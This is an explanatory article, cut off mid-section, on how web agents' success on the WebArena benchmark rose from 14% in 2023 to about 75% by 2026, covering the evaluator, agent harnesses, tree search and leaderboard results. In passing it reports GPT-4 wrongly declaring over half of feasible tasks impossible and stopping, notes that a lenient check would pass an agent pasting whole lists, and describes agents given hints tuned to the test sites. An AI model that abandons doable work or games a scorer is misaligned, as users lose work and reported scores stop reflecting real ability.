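# How AI agents' success rate on the WebArena benchmark rose from 14% in 2023

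## What WebArena measures, and the 14% baseline of July 2023

The WebArena benchmark tests whether an AI system can do everyday tasks in a web browser, such as looking up an order or posting to a forum. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released it in July 2023, and the best system they tried that year completed 14.41% of its 812 tasks. By May 2026, Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard listed three systems above 70%, not far below the 78.24% people reached in the researchers' test.

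The systems on that leaderboard are web agents, each made up of a language model and a program that shows it web pages and carries out the browser actions it chooses. Everything in the agent apart from the model is its harness: the written instructions, the format in which pages reach the model, the list of permitted actions, and any memory, planning or retries. A success rate on WebArena depends on both the model and the harness. In 2023, a single sentence in the harness changed GPT-4's score by almost three points.

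### The websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues chose the kinds of site in *WebArena* by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They settled on four kinds and built a working site for each from open-source software. The shop, OneStopShop, has about 90,000 products. The forum imitates Reddit and has 95 communities and 127,390 posts copied from the original. The GitLab site, where programmers store and discuss code, has 300 projects. The fourth site is the back office of an online store, where the owner manages products, orders and customer records. Agents can also use a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of English Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad.

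The shop, the store administration site and GitLab each account for between 22% and 23% of the tasks, and the map and the forum for about 13% each. The remaining 5.9% need more than one site. In one of these, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map and write the shortest driving route around them into a file on GitLab.

WebArena doesn't use live sites such as Reddit or Amazon because they change their content and layout and block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, so two agents tested six months apart would face different tests. Instead, its sites run on the tester's own machine, each in a Docker container (a sealed package that holds the site's software and data). Many tasks alter that data by placing orders or deleting reviews. Testers should therefore restore the original state after each run through the 812 tasks, according to the project's repository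 notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *webarena* page reproduces.

The agent starts out logged in as a user with an existing account history. The shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years, the GitLab user maintains several popular projects, and the store owner has permission to change anything. A request about "my latest order" therefore has a definite answer. Starting logged in also means that agents never face a login page or a CAPTCHA, which makes WebArena easier than the live web in that respect.

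### What an agent sees and does

At each step, the harness gives the model the address of the current page, a list of open tabs and the content of the tab in view. The content can be a screenshot, the page's raw HTML or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text version of the page. The tree keeps only the elements a user would read or operate, each with a number, a role and a label. For example, a product listing becomes a few short lines containing a link labelled "12 Reviews", a piece of text reading "$49.99" and a button labelled "Add to Cart".

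The model replies with one action. It can click an element, hover over it or type into it, press a key combination, or scroll. It can also open, close and switch tabs, go to an address, or move back and forward through the browsing history. To put the product in the basket, it sends the click command with the number of the "Add to Cart" button, and the harness performs the click and returns the changed page. Because the elements are numbered, the model doesn't have to locate the button on the screen. When the model considers the task finished, it issues a stop command, with an answer if the task requires one.

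### The tasks and the evaluator

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and required each to take more than one or two actions. They started with 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks, and filled the blanks in different ways to make 812 tasks, an average of 3.3 per template. Tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in difficulty. For "Fork metaseq", the agent has to copy one GitLab project, while for "Fork all repos from Facebook" it has to find an organisation's account and copy everything in it.

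Some tasks require the agent to find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others require it to navigate to a particular page, such as the list of proposed code changes awaiting the user's review. The rest require it to change content or settings, for example by posting a question to the New York forum, deleting a scammer's reviews, or, in a demonstration on the WebArena project page, setting up an empty GitLab project with a given name.

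A program called the evaluator decides whether the agent succeeded. For information tasks it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

- `exact_match` requires the two to be identical. It suits questions with one standard answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations.
- `must_include` requires the agent's answer to contain the reference text, whatever else it contains.
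- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the two mean the same. It suits answers that people phrase in many ways, such as a comparison of walking and driving times, where "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" should both pass.

For navigation and content tasks, the evaluator inspects the site. If the task was to ask in the New York forum whether you need a car there, the evaluator finds the newest post and checks that its address belongs to that forum and its text contains the question. If the task was to open a list, it checks the address of the page where the agent stopped. WebArena's evaluator checks the outcome, whereas earlier benchmarks often compared an agent's clicks with a recorded sequence, which penalised different but valid routes.

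About 4% of the tasks are unachievable. For example, the user might ask for OneStopShop's telephone number, which appears nowhere on the site. The agent should answer "N/A", and it fails if it invents a number.

### One task from instruction to verdict

In one task, the agent must find the name and email address of the customer whose phone number is 8015551212. It starts on the store administration site, logged in as the owner. It can open the customer records, type the number into the search box and press Enter. The harness turns the filtered list into an accessibility tree, from which the model reads the name Sean Miller and the address sean@gmail.com. The model then issues the stop command with both in its answer.

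The evaluator now applies `must_include` twice, once for the name and once for the address. An answer containing both passes, whether it is a full sentence or just the name and address. The original evaluation code multiplies the results of its checks, according to the documentation of OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, a later program that reuses it. One failed check therefore reduces the task's score to zero, so an answer with only the name gets no partial credit.

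The same check is also lenient because it looks only for the required text, so an agent that pasted in the entire customer list would also pass. Zhou and colleagues accepted this deliberately because they cared more about whether the key facts were present than how the answer was worded. Later audits, including *WebArena Verified*, found and repaired scoring errors.

### The 2023 baseline

The team's own agents had a simple harness. The prompt described the browser, listed the permitted actions, gave some rules ("You should only issue one action at a time") and included two short examples. At each step the model received the instruction, the current page as an accessibility tree and its own previous action. In some versions the model chose an action immediately, and in others it first reasoned in writing. A run lasted at most 30 steps, and ended sooner if the model kept repeating itself or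 issued three invalid actions in a row.

In the July 2023 paper, the best agent, GPT-4 with written reasoning, scored 10.59%. GPT-3.5 scored 7.38% with reasoning and 7.14% without. The team then rechecked the whole dataset, fixed the annotation errors it found and improved the prompts. The familiar 14.41% comes from this corrected version, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 24 October 2023, about three months after the benchmark's release.

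The second round also varied one sentence of the prompt, which told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Written reasoning | Told to stop at impossible tasks | All tasks | Achievable tasks | Unachievable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | no | 14.41 | 13.02 | 44.44 |
| GPT-4 | yes | yes | 11.70 | 8.63 | 77.78 |
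| GPT-3.5 | yes | yes | 8.75 | 6.44 | 58.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | yes | 6.41 | 4.90 | 38.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | no | 6.16 | 6.06 | 8.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | no | 5.10 | 4.90 | 8.33 |
| Google's text-bison-001 | yes | yes | 5.05 | 4.00 | 27.78 |
| Humans | – | yes | 78.24 | 77.30 | 100.00 |

With the sentence in its prompt, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks (428 tasks) impossible, according to Zhou and colleagues. When asked to fork all of Facebook's projects, it searched GitLab for "Facebook" and got an empty list, because the site searches project names by default. Facebook's account was one click away under "Users", but GPT-4 concluded that no such projects existed and stopped.

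Converted to counts, the percentages imply 36 unachievable tasks and 776 achievable ones. When told to stop at impossible tasks, GPT-4 recognised 28 of the 36 and completed 67 achievable tasks. Nearly three in ten of its successes in that 11.70% run therefore came from correctly declining to act. Without that advice, it recognised only 16 impossible tasks but completed 101 achievable ones, a net gain of 22 tasks. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would have scored about 4.4%, close to text-bison-001's score.

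The sentence had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, raising its score from 6.16% to 8.75% when the model reasoned in writing. Almost all of the gain came from unachievable tasks. The same words in a harness can help one model and hurt another, which makes it harder to credit a score to the model alone.

GPT-4 also tended to act on the first relevant information it found. When asked for the best-selling product of 2022, it took the answer from the store's opening page, which ranks only recent purchases, instead of generating a sales report for the year. On another task, it kept typing "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words until it ran out of steps. The researchers suspected that the models' training on dialogue caused these failures, since a chatbot responds to what is in front of it and seldom needs to explore, but they did not test this.

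Success on one version of a task was also a poor predictor of success on another. Among the 61 templates with at least one success, GPT-4 solved every version of the task for only four, and GPT-3.5 for none. Differences in difficulty between versions explain part of this, as the two forking tasks show. Chance probably explains some of the rest, because the team ran the models at a setting that makes their choices more random, hoping they would explore more.

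### The human score

The 78.24% comes from a small study in which five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They took 110 seconds per task on average and succeeded on 74.68% of the information tasks and 81.32% of the others.

Half of the human failures were small mistakes. People misread the question and gave a distance instead of a travel time, filled in only part of a form, or gave a customer's name but left out the email address. The other half were more serious errors. The evaluator gives no partial credit, so a person who makes a small mistake fails the task, just like an agent that never finds the right page. This is one reason people who use such sites with ease scored well below 100%.

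The human figure, though reported to two decimal places, is also imprecise. With 170 tasks, chance in the selection of tasks alone gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. *cotomi Act* (2026), which tested a newer agent on the same subset, gives the number of tasks as 179 instead of 170. The students also attempted only one task from each selected template, while agents normally attempt all 812 tasks, so templates with many versions count more in an agent's score than in the human score.

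The comparison quoted most often also involves different instructions. The students received largely the same guidelines as the models, including advice about impossible tasks, but the GPT-4 run that scored 14.41% did not have that advice. Under matching instructions, GPT-4 scored 11.70%, which widens its gap with the students from 63.8 to 66.5 percentage points.

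## 2023 and 2024: better agent designs lift scores from 14% to the mid-50s

During 2024, the best reported WebArena score rose from about 15% to 57%. Most of the agents behind the rise used OpenAI's GPT-4 or its successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but the gains came mainly from redesigning the harness. The newer models did little for the score on their own. GPT-4 had scored 14.41% in the original harness. *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 16.5% for GPT-4 Turbo in the same harness, and *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) reports 13.1% for GPT-4o.

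An early advance was BrowserGym, a general-purpose environment for building and testing web agents, which *WorkArena* introduced in March 2024 alongside a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow software. BrowserGym's GPT-4 agent scored 23.5% on WebArena. It gave the model the page's HTML as well as the accessibility tree, and offered a different set of actions. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) ran it with the accessibility tree alone and got 15.0%, which suggests that the HTML accounted for much of the gain. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) later turned the environment into a common interface for web benchmarks and compared several models on six of them.

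### SteP and its hand-written policies

SteP, from the software company ASAPP, reached 33.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) wrote 14 "policies" for it, each a short prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of sub-task, such as searching through orders. One policy is in control at a time. It can issue a browser action, call another policy, or finish and return a result to the policy that called it. The harness tracks these calls in a stack, adding a policy when it is called and removing it when it finishes.

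For example, to find every change a user has made to any project's code, one policy searches the list of projects. For each project, it calls another copy of itself, which searches that project's changes and returns the results.

To test whether the stack mattered, Sodhi and colleagues also put the policies' instructions and examples into a single prompt. This agent scored 20% with a limit of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments models read) and 23% with 8,000, still ten points below SteP. On some tasks the longer prompt did worse than the shorter one, which the researchers attributed to the model having more text to attend to. SteP called the model more often but used fewer tokens, about 22,700 per successful task compared with 52,000 for the longer prompt.

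The first version of the paper, from October 2023, described an earlier design called HeaP. The version with the 33.5% score cites a preprint from February 2024, so the score dates from that month or later. The project page of Sodhi and colleagues (2024) lists 35.8%, as did the WebArena leaderboard by July.

That month, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that the leaderboard score was misleading for anyone choosing an agent for real websites, because SteP's policies contain knowledge of the test sites. For example, SteP opens a forum user's profile by adding `/user/` and the user's name to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. Kapoor and colleagues expected drastically lower accuracy on unfamiliar sites, where none of the hard-coded advice would apply. WebArena has no hidden tasks or websites that could be used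 to test this.

They also found errors in SteP's evaluation. Its developers had left out eight of the 812 tasks, and their log files listed some failed tasks as successes. If SteP had failed all eight missing tasks, its score would drop only from 33.5% to 33.1%. The forum's posting limits also disrupted 30 of SteP's 129 forum tasks, which probably lowered its score. Yang and colleagues later reran SteP on all 812 tasks with a corrected evaluator and got 33.3%, so the errors don't explain its lead over earlier agents.

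The objection about site knowledge is harder to answer, and Sodhi and colleagues themselves list the hand-written policies as a limitation. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that the design suited SteP's purpose, which was to combine policies for tasks known in advance, and held benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts. The single-prompt test also partly counters the objection, because the single-prompt agent had much of the same advice and still scored ten points lower.

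Such advice does not always help, either. When Yang and colleagues added SteP's strategies to their own agent, its score on the shopping site rose from 40.6% to 46.5%, but its overall score fell from 43.1% to 41.1%. The strategies included an instruction that the full list of forums was under "Alphabetical", and on one task the agent kept leaving the right forum to look at that list.

### Routines the agent writes for itself

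In September 2024, Wang and colleagues reached 35.5% with GPT-4 and no hand-written policies. Their agent, Agent Workflow Memory, attempts the tasks for one website in sequence. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without access to WebArena's evaluation. If it judges the attempt successful, the model extracts reusable routines and replaces the specifics with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The harness then adds these routines to the prompt for later tasks.

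Routines can build on one another. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then used those steps as the start of a routine for finding a place's zip code. Most of the improvement on that site came within the first 40 tasks.

WebArena's templates make this kind of learning easier than usual, because a routine from one version of a task may fit the next almost exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their agent on only one task per template. It scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym using the accessibility tree alone. On the full benchmark, the scores were 35.5% and 15.0%, so the lead shrank from 20.5 points to 12.7. Repeated templates probably account for some of the gain, but most of it remained without them.

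Both leads are approximate. The second test had only about 200 tasks, and the 15.0% score may be too low, because the same agent's scores on the five individual sites average nearly 19%.

### AgentOccam's simpler pages and actions

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, took a different approach in October 2024 with AgentOccam, an agent that simplifies what the model sees and what it may do. They reasoned that language models learn mainly from text and have little experience of moving a mouse or reading a web page's code. AgentOccam contains no advice about the test sites and no worked examples. It scored 43.1% with GPT-4 Turbo, or 45.7% with an added "judge".

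They started from the original WebArena harness and added their changes one at a time:

| Harness | Success rate (%) | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.5 | 6.2 |
| + reduced set of actions | 25.9 | 13.3 |
| + whole page shown, no scrolling | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| + simplified page text | 37.1 | 12.0 |
| + selected parts of earlier pages | 38.2 | 8.6 |
| + planning commands (AgentOccam) | 43.1 | 9.0 |
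| + judge | 45.7 | 9.4 |

The biggest gain, 9.4 points, came from changing the list of actions the agent could take. Yang and colleagues removed hovering, key combinations, tab controls and typing in web addresses, and added a command for taking notes. The agent then worked on each task for about twice as many steps. Next they removed scrolling and gave the agent the whole page at once, because it tended to scroll up and down when it didn't know what to do.

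Whole pages are long, so AgentOccam's harness also shortens them. An accessibility tree often lists a link called "My Account" and the text "My Account" inside it as separate elements. The harness merges the two and turns tables into a plainer format. To limit the history, the model marks the elements that matter on each page, and the harness carries forward only those and their neighbours. This barely changed the success rate but cut the average task from 12.0 steps to 8.6.

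The planning commands let the model start a sub-plan or abandon one that isn't working. The harness then hides the steps from other plans. The agent scored 4.9 points higher with these commands, a gain of about 40 tasks. But it used them only 81 times in the whole benchmark, so some of that gain may be chance variation between runs.

At each step, the model proposes several actions and the judge, a second call to GPT-4 Turbo, chooses one. The judge helped on tasks such as finding a suitable forum for a post, where the basic agent tended to pick the first plausible name.

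The same changes raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 11.6% to 33.7% on a subset of 190 tasks, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 44.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The planning commands added 7.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.6 for Gemini, so even a general design helps some models more than others. Later teams also ran AgentOccam with newer models.

AgentOccam's ten-point lead over SteP comes from one of the better-controlled comparisons of the period, since Yang and colleagues tested both agents with GPT-4 Turbo on the same websites and scored them with the same corrected evaluator. Its lead over Agent Workflow Memory is less certain, because that agent's 35.5% comes from a different test with a different version of GPT-4.

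### Tree search

The agents described so far mostly commit to one action at a time. If they take a wrong turn, they have to notice it and find their own way back. Koh and colleagues added tree search in July 2024, which lets an agent try several actions, compare where they lead and return to the most promising page. It works as follows:

1. The harness samples GPT-4o's choice of next action 20 times and keeps the five most common answers.
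2. It tries these actions and puts the resulting pages in a queue. Each page starts with the score of the page before it.
3. It takes the highest-ranked page from the queue and has GPT-4o assess it 20 times. An assessment counts as 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the way and 0 if it has gone wrong. The page's new score is the average. Twelve assessments of "complete", six of "on the way" and two of "wrong" would give 0.75.
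4. If the score is high enough, or the search has used up its budget of 20 pages, the agent goes to the best page found so far. Otherwise the harness proposes new actions from the page it has just scored, to a depth of five, and repeats the process.

The next page in the queue may be on a different branch, so the agent has to backtrack. The browser's back button is unreliable because it can lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page. Koh and colleagues' harness instead resets the website and replays every action that led to the target page. Returning to a page four actions deep therefore takes a reset and four actions before the agent can try anything new. The search can also require up to 20 times as many model calls. On a live shop, a reset wouldn't cancel an order the agent had placed while exploring.

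Search raised GPT-4o's score from 15.0% to 19.2%, with both agents limited to five actions per task. It raised the score of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 7.6% to 10.1%. Because the model and the action limit stayed the same in each comparison, these results show the effect of search much more directly than comparing two separately built agents would.

These results don't show whether a simpler method could have made better use of the extra computation. Kapoor and colleagues had found that on a programming benchmark, plain retries matched elaborate agents at much lower cost. Koh and colleagues tested a similar alternative on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. Without search, GPT-4o completed 24.5% of them. When it made several complete attempts and kept the one with the best score, its success rate levelled off at about 30%. A small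 tree search, which used about as much computation as five attempts, reached 32%, only four tasks more. The full search reached 37%, and 43.5% when the harness used the benchmark's real verdicts in place of GPT-4o's assessments, so better scoring of pages would have helped considerably.

### How far search went with GPT-4o

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem et al., December 2025) reported 54.6% with GPT-4o. Its agent also uses tree search but wastes fewer attempts. It discards impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button, before trying them. It also varies the history shown to the model so that the proposed actions differ more, and merges equivalent proposals.

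WebOperator also backtracks in fewer steps. It jumps to the address of the nearest page that it can safely reload, then repeats only the last few actions, such as filling in a form, rather than replaying everything from the start. It first tries this in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

WebOperator assumes that most button clicks and Enter key presses could permanently change a site, so it postpones them while it explores safer options. After an action, it checks the type of request the browser sent, since some types only fetch a page while others usually change stored data. If the action did change something, earlier pages may no longer be valid, so the agent discards them and starts a new search from the current page.

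WebOperator scored more than 41 points higher than the 13.1% GPT-4o achieved in the original 2023 harness. Both used GPT-4o to choose actions, though they may have used different versions of it, so the comparison is strong evidence that the original harness left most of the model's ability on these tasks unused. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from tree search, because WebOperator also changed the prompts, the available actions and the number of model calls, and it ranks actions with a separate scoring model. In Koh and colleagues' controlled test, adding search alone raised the score by 4.2 points, although their version of search was much cruder.

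### The two highest scores of 2024

Jace AI set the year's record in August 2024, when it announced that its agent AWA 1.5 had scored 57.14%. The previous record was 35.8%. The company published few details, but Albert's *AWA 1.5 Achieves Breakthrough Performance on WebArena Benchmark* describes an agent that reads both the page's HTML and screenshots. It makes a plan, revises it as it goes and remembers its earlier reasoning. It can also issue several actions at once, for example to fill in a whole form.

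Several test conditions probably lowered the score. Albert reports that the map site was partly broken, that the forum limited how often the agent could post, and that the team ran five to ten tasks in parallel, some of which interfered with each other. But the agent was also given general rules, such as keeping answers short, that helped it meet the evaluator's requirements. Albert doesn't name the language model inside AWA 1.5, and the system is closed, so the 21-point jump could reflect a better harness, a better model or both.

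*ScribeAgent* (November 2024) reached 53.0% by changing the model as well as the harness. Its developers fine-tuned an open model, training it further on examples of web tasks, and paired it with GPT-4o. The examples came from Scribe, a program that records people's actions in their browsers to make step-by-step guides. Two months of recordings yielded tasks from more than 250 web domains, with an average of 11 steps each and about 6 billion tokens in total. Each recording linked a stated goal to the actions a person took to achieve it, whereas AgentOccam had to work around the model's lack of such training. The recordings are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the training or easily tell how much of the score came from the data and how much from the harness.

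## 2025 and 2026: Operator, CUGA and scores above 70%

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a web agent for its Pro subscribers in the United States, and reported a WebArena score of 58.1%. IBM reached 61.7% the following month, and by February 2026 three systems had passed 70%. These gains are harder to explain than those of 2024, because most teams changed the model and the harness together, and several companies published little about either.

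### Operator

Operator takes only screenshots as input and works with a virtual mouse and keyboard, whereas most agents of 2024 read a text version of each page and chose elements by number. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, which combines GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. At each step, Operator's model receives a new screenshot, writes out its reasoning about the screenshots and actions so far, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It continues until it considers the task finished or needs the user, for example to enter login details.

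Because the model needs no list of page elements, it can also operate desktop software. Agents with such a general interface had done much worse on WebArena than agents built for browsers. The best general agent had scored 36.2%, almost 22 points below Operator. Operator beat the overall record, Jace AI's 57.1%, by only one point, or about eight tasks, a difference that chance variation between runs could explain.

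Operator's instructions also included hints specific to each test site. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reproduces these hints and credits the idea to SteP. Two of the forum hints, on finding a user's posts and the full list of forums, match SteP's advice. The hints for the store administration site explain how to generate reports, the step GPT-4 missed in 2023 when asked for the best-selling product of 2022. OpenAI's sample prompt for the site contains the same question.

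Other instructions helped Operator satisfy the evaluator by telling it to keep answers short, leave country codes out of phone numbers, write distances as "5km" and answer "N/A" if a task was impossible. Operator had one attempt at each task, but up to 200 steps, compared with 30 for the agents of 2023.

Neither document gives a WebArena score without the hints. OpenAI did compare requests with and without advice on a live site, where it asked the agent to find a London concert hall for a particular day. The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 without those details.

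### CUGA

IBM concentrated on the harness. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes CUGA, an agent whose plan controller decides what needs doing and assigns the work to specialised sub-agents. IBM has since published the code and tried the agent in a business setting, according to *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (2025).

The developers improved CUGA in rounds. The early rounds used small samples of tasks, which kept them cheap. The first sample had only 22 tasks, and an early version of the agent completed about 15% of them, or roughly three. The developers studied the failures, changed the agent and tested it again on larger samples until they reached all 812 tasks.

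The rise from 15% to 61.7% is an imprecise measure of what this process achieved because the first figure comes from so few tasks. The failures also occurred on the benchmark itself, so some of the repairs may work only on its websites. *cotomi Act* classes CUGA, like Operator and SteP, as a system with site-specific hints.

CUGA scored higher than AgentOccam on every site in the comparison compiled in *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its lead was largest on the store administration site (62.6% against 38.9%) and smallest on the forum (75.5% against 67.0%). IBM hasn't disclosed which model produced CUGA's overall score of 61.7%, as Steel.dev notes, so a newer model may account for part of the lead.

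### From 61.7% to 75.7%

The table lists the main scores since January 2025. All of them come from the systems' own developers.

| Date | System | Success rate (%) | Language model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Operator | 58.1 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Company, closed |
| Feb 2025 | CUGA | 61.7 | Not disclosed | Company, open code |
| Sep 2025 | DeepSky Agent | 66.9 | Not disclosed | Company, no details published |
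| Oct 2025 | Narada | 64.2 | Not disclosed | Company, closed |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a hosted vision model | Company, partly open code |
| Dec 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2 | GPT-5 | Open code |
| Jan 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6 | Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | Company, open code |
| Feb 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3 (73.2 of all tasks) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open code |
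| May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7 | Not named | Company, no code with the paper |

According to these dates, Narada never held the record, because DeepSky's higher score came a month earlier. DeepSky's score is the hardest to assess because Steel.dev found no public account of the agent beyond its entry on a community leaderboard.

ColorBrowserAgent and OpAgent have almost the same overall score, but ColorBrowserAgent leads by almost 14 points on the shopping site, while OpAgent leads by more than 15 on the map. An agent that matched the better of the two on each site would score at least 71% on every site and about 76% overall, so both agents still had room to improve.

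WebTactix, which uses tree search, completed 594 tasks and failed 205. Its developers recorded the other 13 as "N/A" and excluded them, for a score of 74.3% (594 of 799). Over all 812 tasks, the usual denominator, the score is 73.2%, which still beats OpAgent by about 13 tasks.

The agent cotomi Act, from the Japanese company NEC, has the highest score, 75.7%. Its harness describes in words what has changed on the page since the last step, such as a "Submit" button appearing. For earlier steps, it keeps these descriptions and discards the pages themselves. By default it shows the model only the part of a page visible on screen, and the model can request the rest, whereas AgentOccam shows the whole page at once.

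NEC's researchers tested these choices with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 82 tasks from WebArena-Verified, the audited version of the benchmark. Giving the agent descriptions of what had changed along with the full page raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.3%. Replacing old pages with these descriptions cut the text per step from 23,900 tokens to 6,300 with about the same accuracy. Showing only the visible part of the page reduced the time per task from 471 seconds to 184.

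Two further techniques use extra computation. The harness asks the model for several possible actions, usually five at most, and takes the most common one. It also gives independent parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel. Together, these techniques raised cotomi Act's score from 76.5% to 80.4% on the subset of tasks that people had attempted, but only from 74.4% to 75.7% on the whole benchmark.

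NEC says its agent cotomi Act, at 80.4%, was the first AI to surpass the human score of 78.2%. The lead is about four of the 179 tasks. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict on cotomi Act and corrected the mistakes, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those of agents scored by the automatic evaluator alone. However, cotomi Act received no hints about the websites, only clarifications of the answer format.

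The subset appears to be slightly easier than the full benchmark. SteP, CUGA, OpAgent and cotomi Act all score 2.6 to 7.3 points higher on it. Comparing an agent's result on all 812 tasks with the human score therefore probably makes the agent look a little worse than it is.

### Better models or better harnesses

The best evidence that harnesses still matter comes from *CI4A*, a January 2026 paper that tested several agents on a refactored version of WebArena. It reports 26.4% for a basic WebArena agent and 69.2% for AgentOccam when both read pages as text. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)*, a page that collects the results, lists GPT-5 as the model in three of them. Since the model is the same, the difference of almost 43 points comes from the harness.

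The paper's own agent, Eous, scored 75.3% with text and 86.3% with images. It has tools that carry out a whole operation on part of a page, such as filling in a complex form control, where other agents need several clicks and keystrokes. It averaged 4.5 steps per task, compared with 10.7 for the baseline. The test environment differs from the original WebArena's, so the 86.3% is not a record for the original benchmark.

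The same results give a rough idea of how much the model contributes. AgentOccam scored 43.1% with GPT-4 Turbo on the original tasks, 26 points less than with GPT-5 on the refactored ones. The original harness scored 16.5% with GPT-4 Turbo, only 10 points less than the basic agent scored with GPT-5. Both differences are approximate because the tasks changed, but they suggest that a better model raises the score more when the harness is good. If so, the progress can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the harness.

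Some newer models do well with few added components. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports 46.7% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking, a model with only 8 billion parameters, trained to operate screens. AgentOccam had reached 45.7% with GPT-4 Turbo, planning commands and a judge. Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 58.9% without external tools, slightly more than Operator.

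Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, argue that agent design is the real obstacle. They say that most agents lack people's ability to focus on the relevant part of a page, remember over time how a site is organised, and carry out common procedures fluently. Their agent scored 56.3% using a small vision model and GLM-4-32B, an open model they did not train further. It came close to AWA 1.5's 57.1% with models that anyone can download. The result supports their argument only up to a point, because their agent still scored 17 points below WebTactix, which uses a model about twenty times the size.

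#### OpAgent's two results

OpAgent seems to compare a model directly with a full system. Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open vision model. A second model judged each attempt from its screenshots, and the training program gave small penalties for actions that failed or had no useful effect. The success rate rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. Both figures are pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a single attempt would score lower.

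The training used WebArena's own test tasks, though not their answers. Much of the improvement came from the map site, where the score rose from 8.2% to 42.3%. The gains on the other four sites ranged from 3.5 to 9.3 points.

The full OpAgent system scored 71.6%. It divides the work among four modules:

- The planner chooses the next instruction.
- The grounder turns that instruction into a click or keystroke at a particular place on the screen.
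- The reflector checks whether the action worked, and takes notes.
- The summariser writes the final answer.

The difference between 38.1% and 71.6% doesn't measure the effect of this harness, because the full system doesn't use the 38.1% model. Gemini 3 Pro runs three of the modules, and a different Qwen model, which Guo and colleagues trained on recorded examples, runs the grounder. They also added hints for each website. The two results do show that their own trained model was far from sufficient, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends heavily on prompt engineering and on coordinating several agents.

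#### Comparisons with the same model

*ActionEngine* (2026) removes part of this problem by comparing three harnesses on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: AgentOccam, Claude Code with a browser-control tool, and the paper's own system, which builds a map of each website's pages and functions. The test covers the shop, the store administration site, the forum and GitLab.

Even in this comparison, only ActionEngine practises beforehand. It attempts one generated task for each WebArena template and corrects its map when something fails, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its design from that of practice on similar tasks. The researchers also reviewed all three agents' failed tasks by hand and accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

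Among the listed systems whose developers named the model, none that relied on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o without additional training has beaten the 54.6% that Dihan and colleagues got from GPT-4o. Every system with a named model that scored 68% or above used a model from 2025, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Better harnesses can therefore account for most of the rise to the mid-50s, but the scores above 70% probably needed better models as well.

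### The shape of the curve

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, says WebArena scores "steadily increased" from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026. It puts the best agents within four points of the human success rate, the smallest gap among the agent benchmarks it covers. The 74.3% is WebTactix's score without the 13 missing tasks. Over all 812 tasks, the gap is 5.1 points, still smaller than the six points the survey gives for OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers.

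The record rose more slowly after August 2024. It climbed 42.7 points in the 13 months from July 2023 to August 2024, or 3.3 a month. Over the next 18 months, to February 2026, it rose another 16.0 points, or 0.9 a month. The early rise is counted from the benchmark's release, but the 14.41% baseline score appeared in October 2023, and counting from then would make the early rise faster.

Percentage points can exaggerate a slowdown near a ceiling. An agent that improves from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of its failures, while one that improves from 90% to 95% eliminates half of them. Log-odds allow for this. The odds are the number of successes per failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

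log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate as a fraction.

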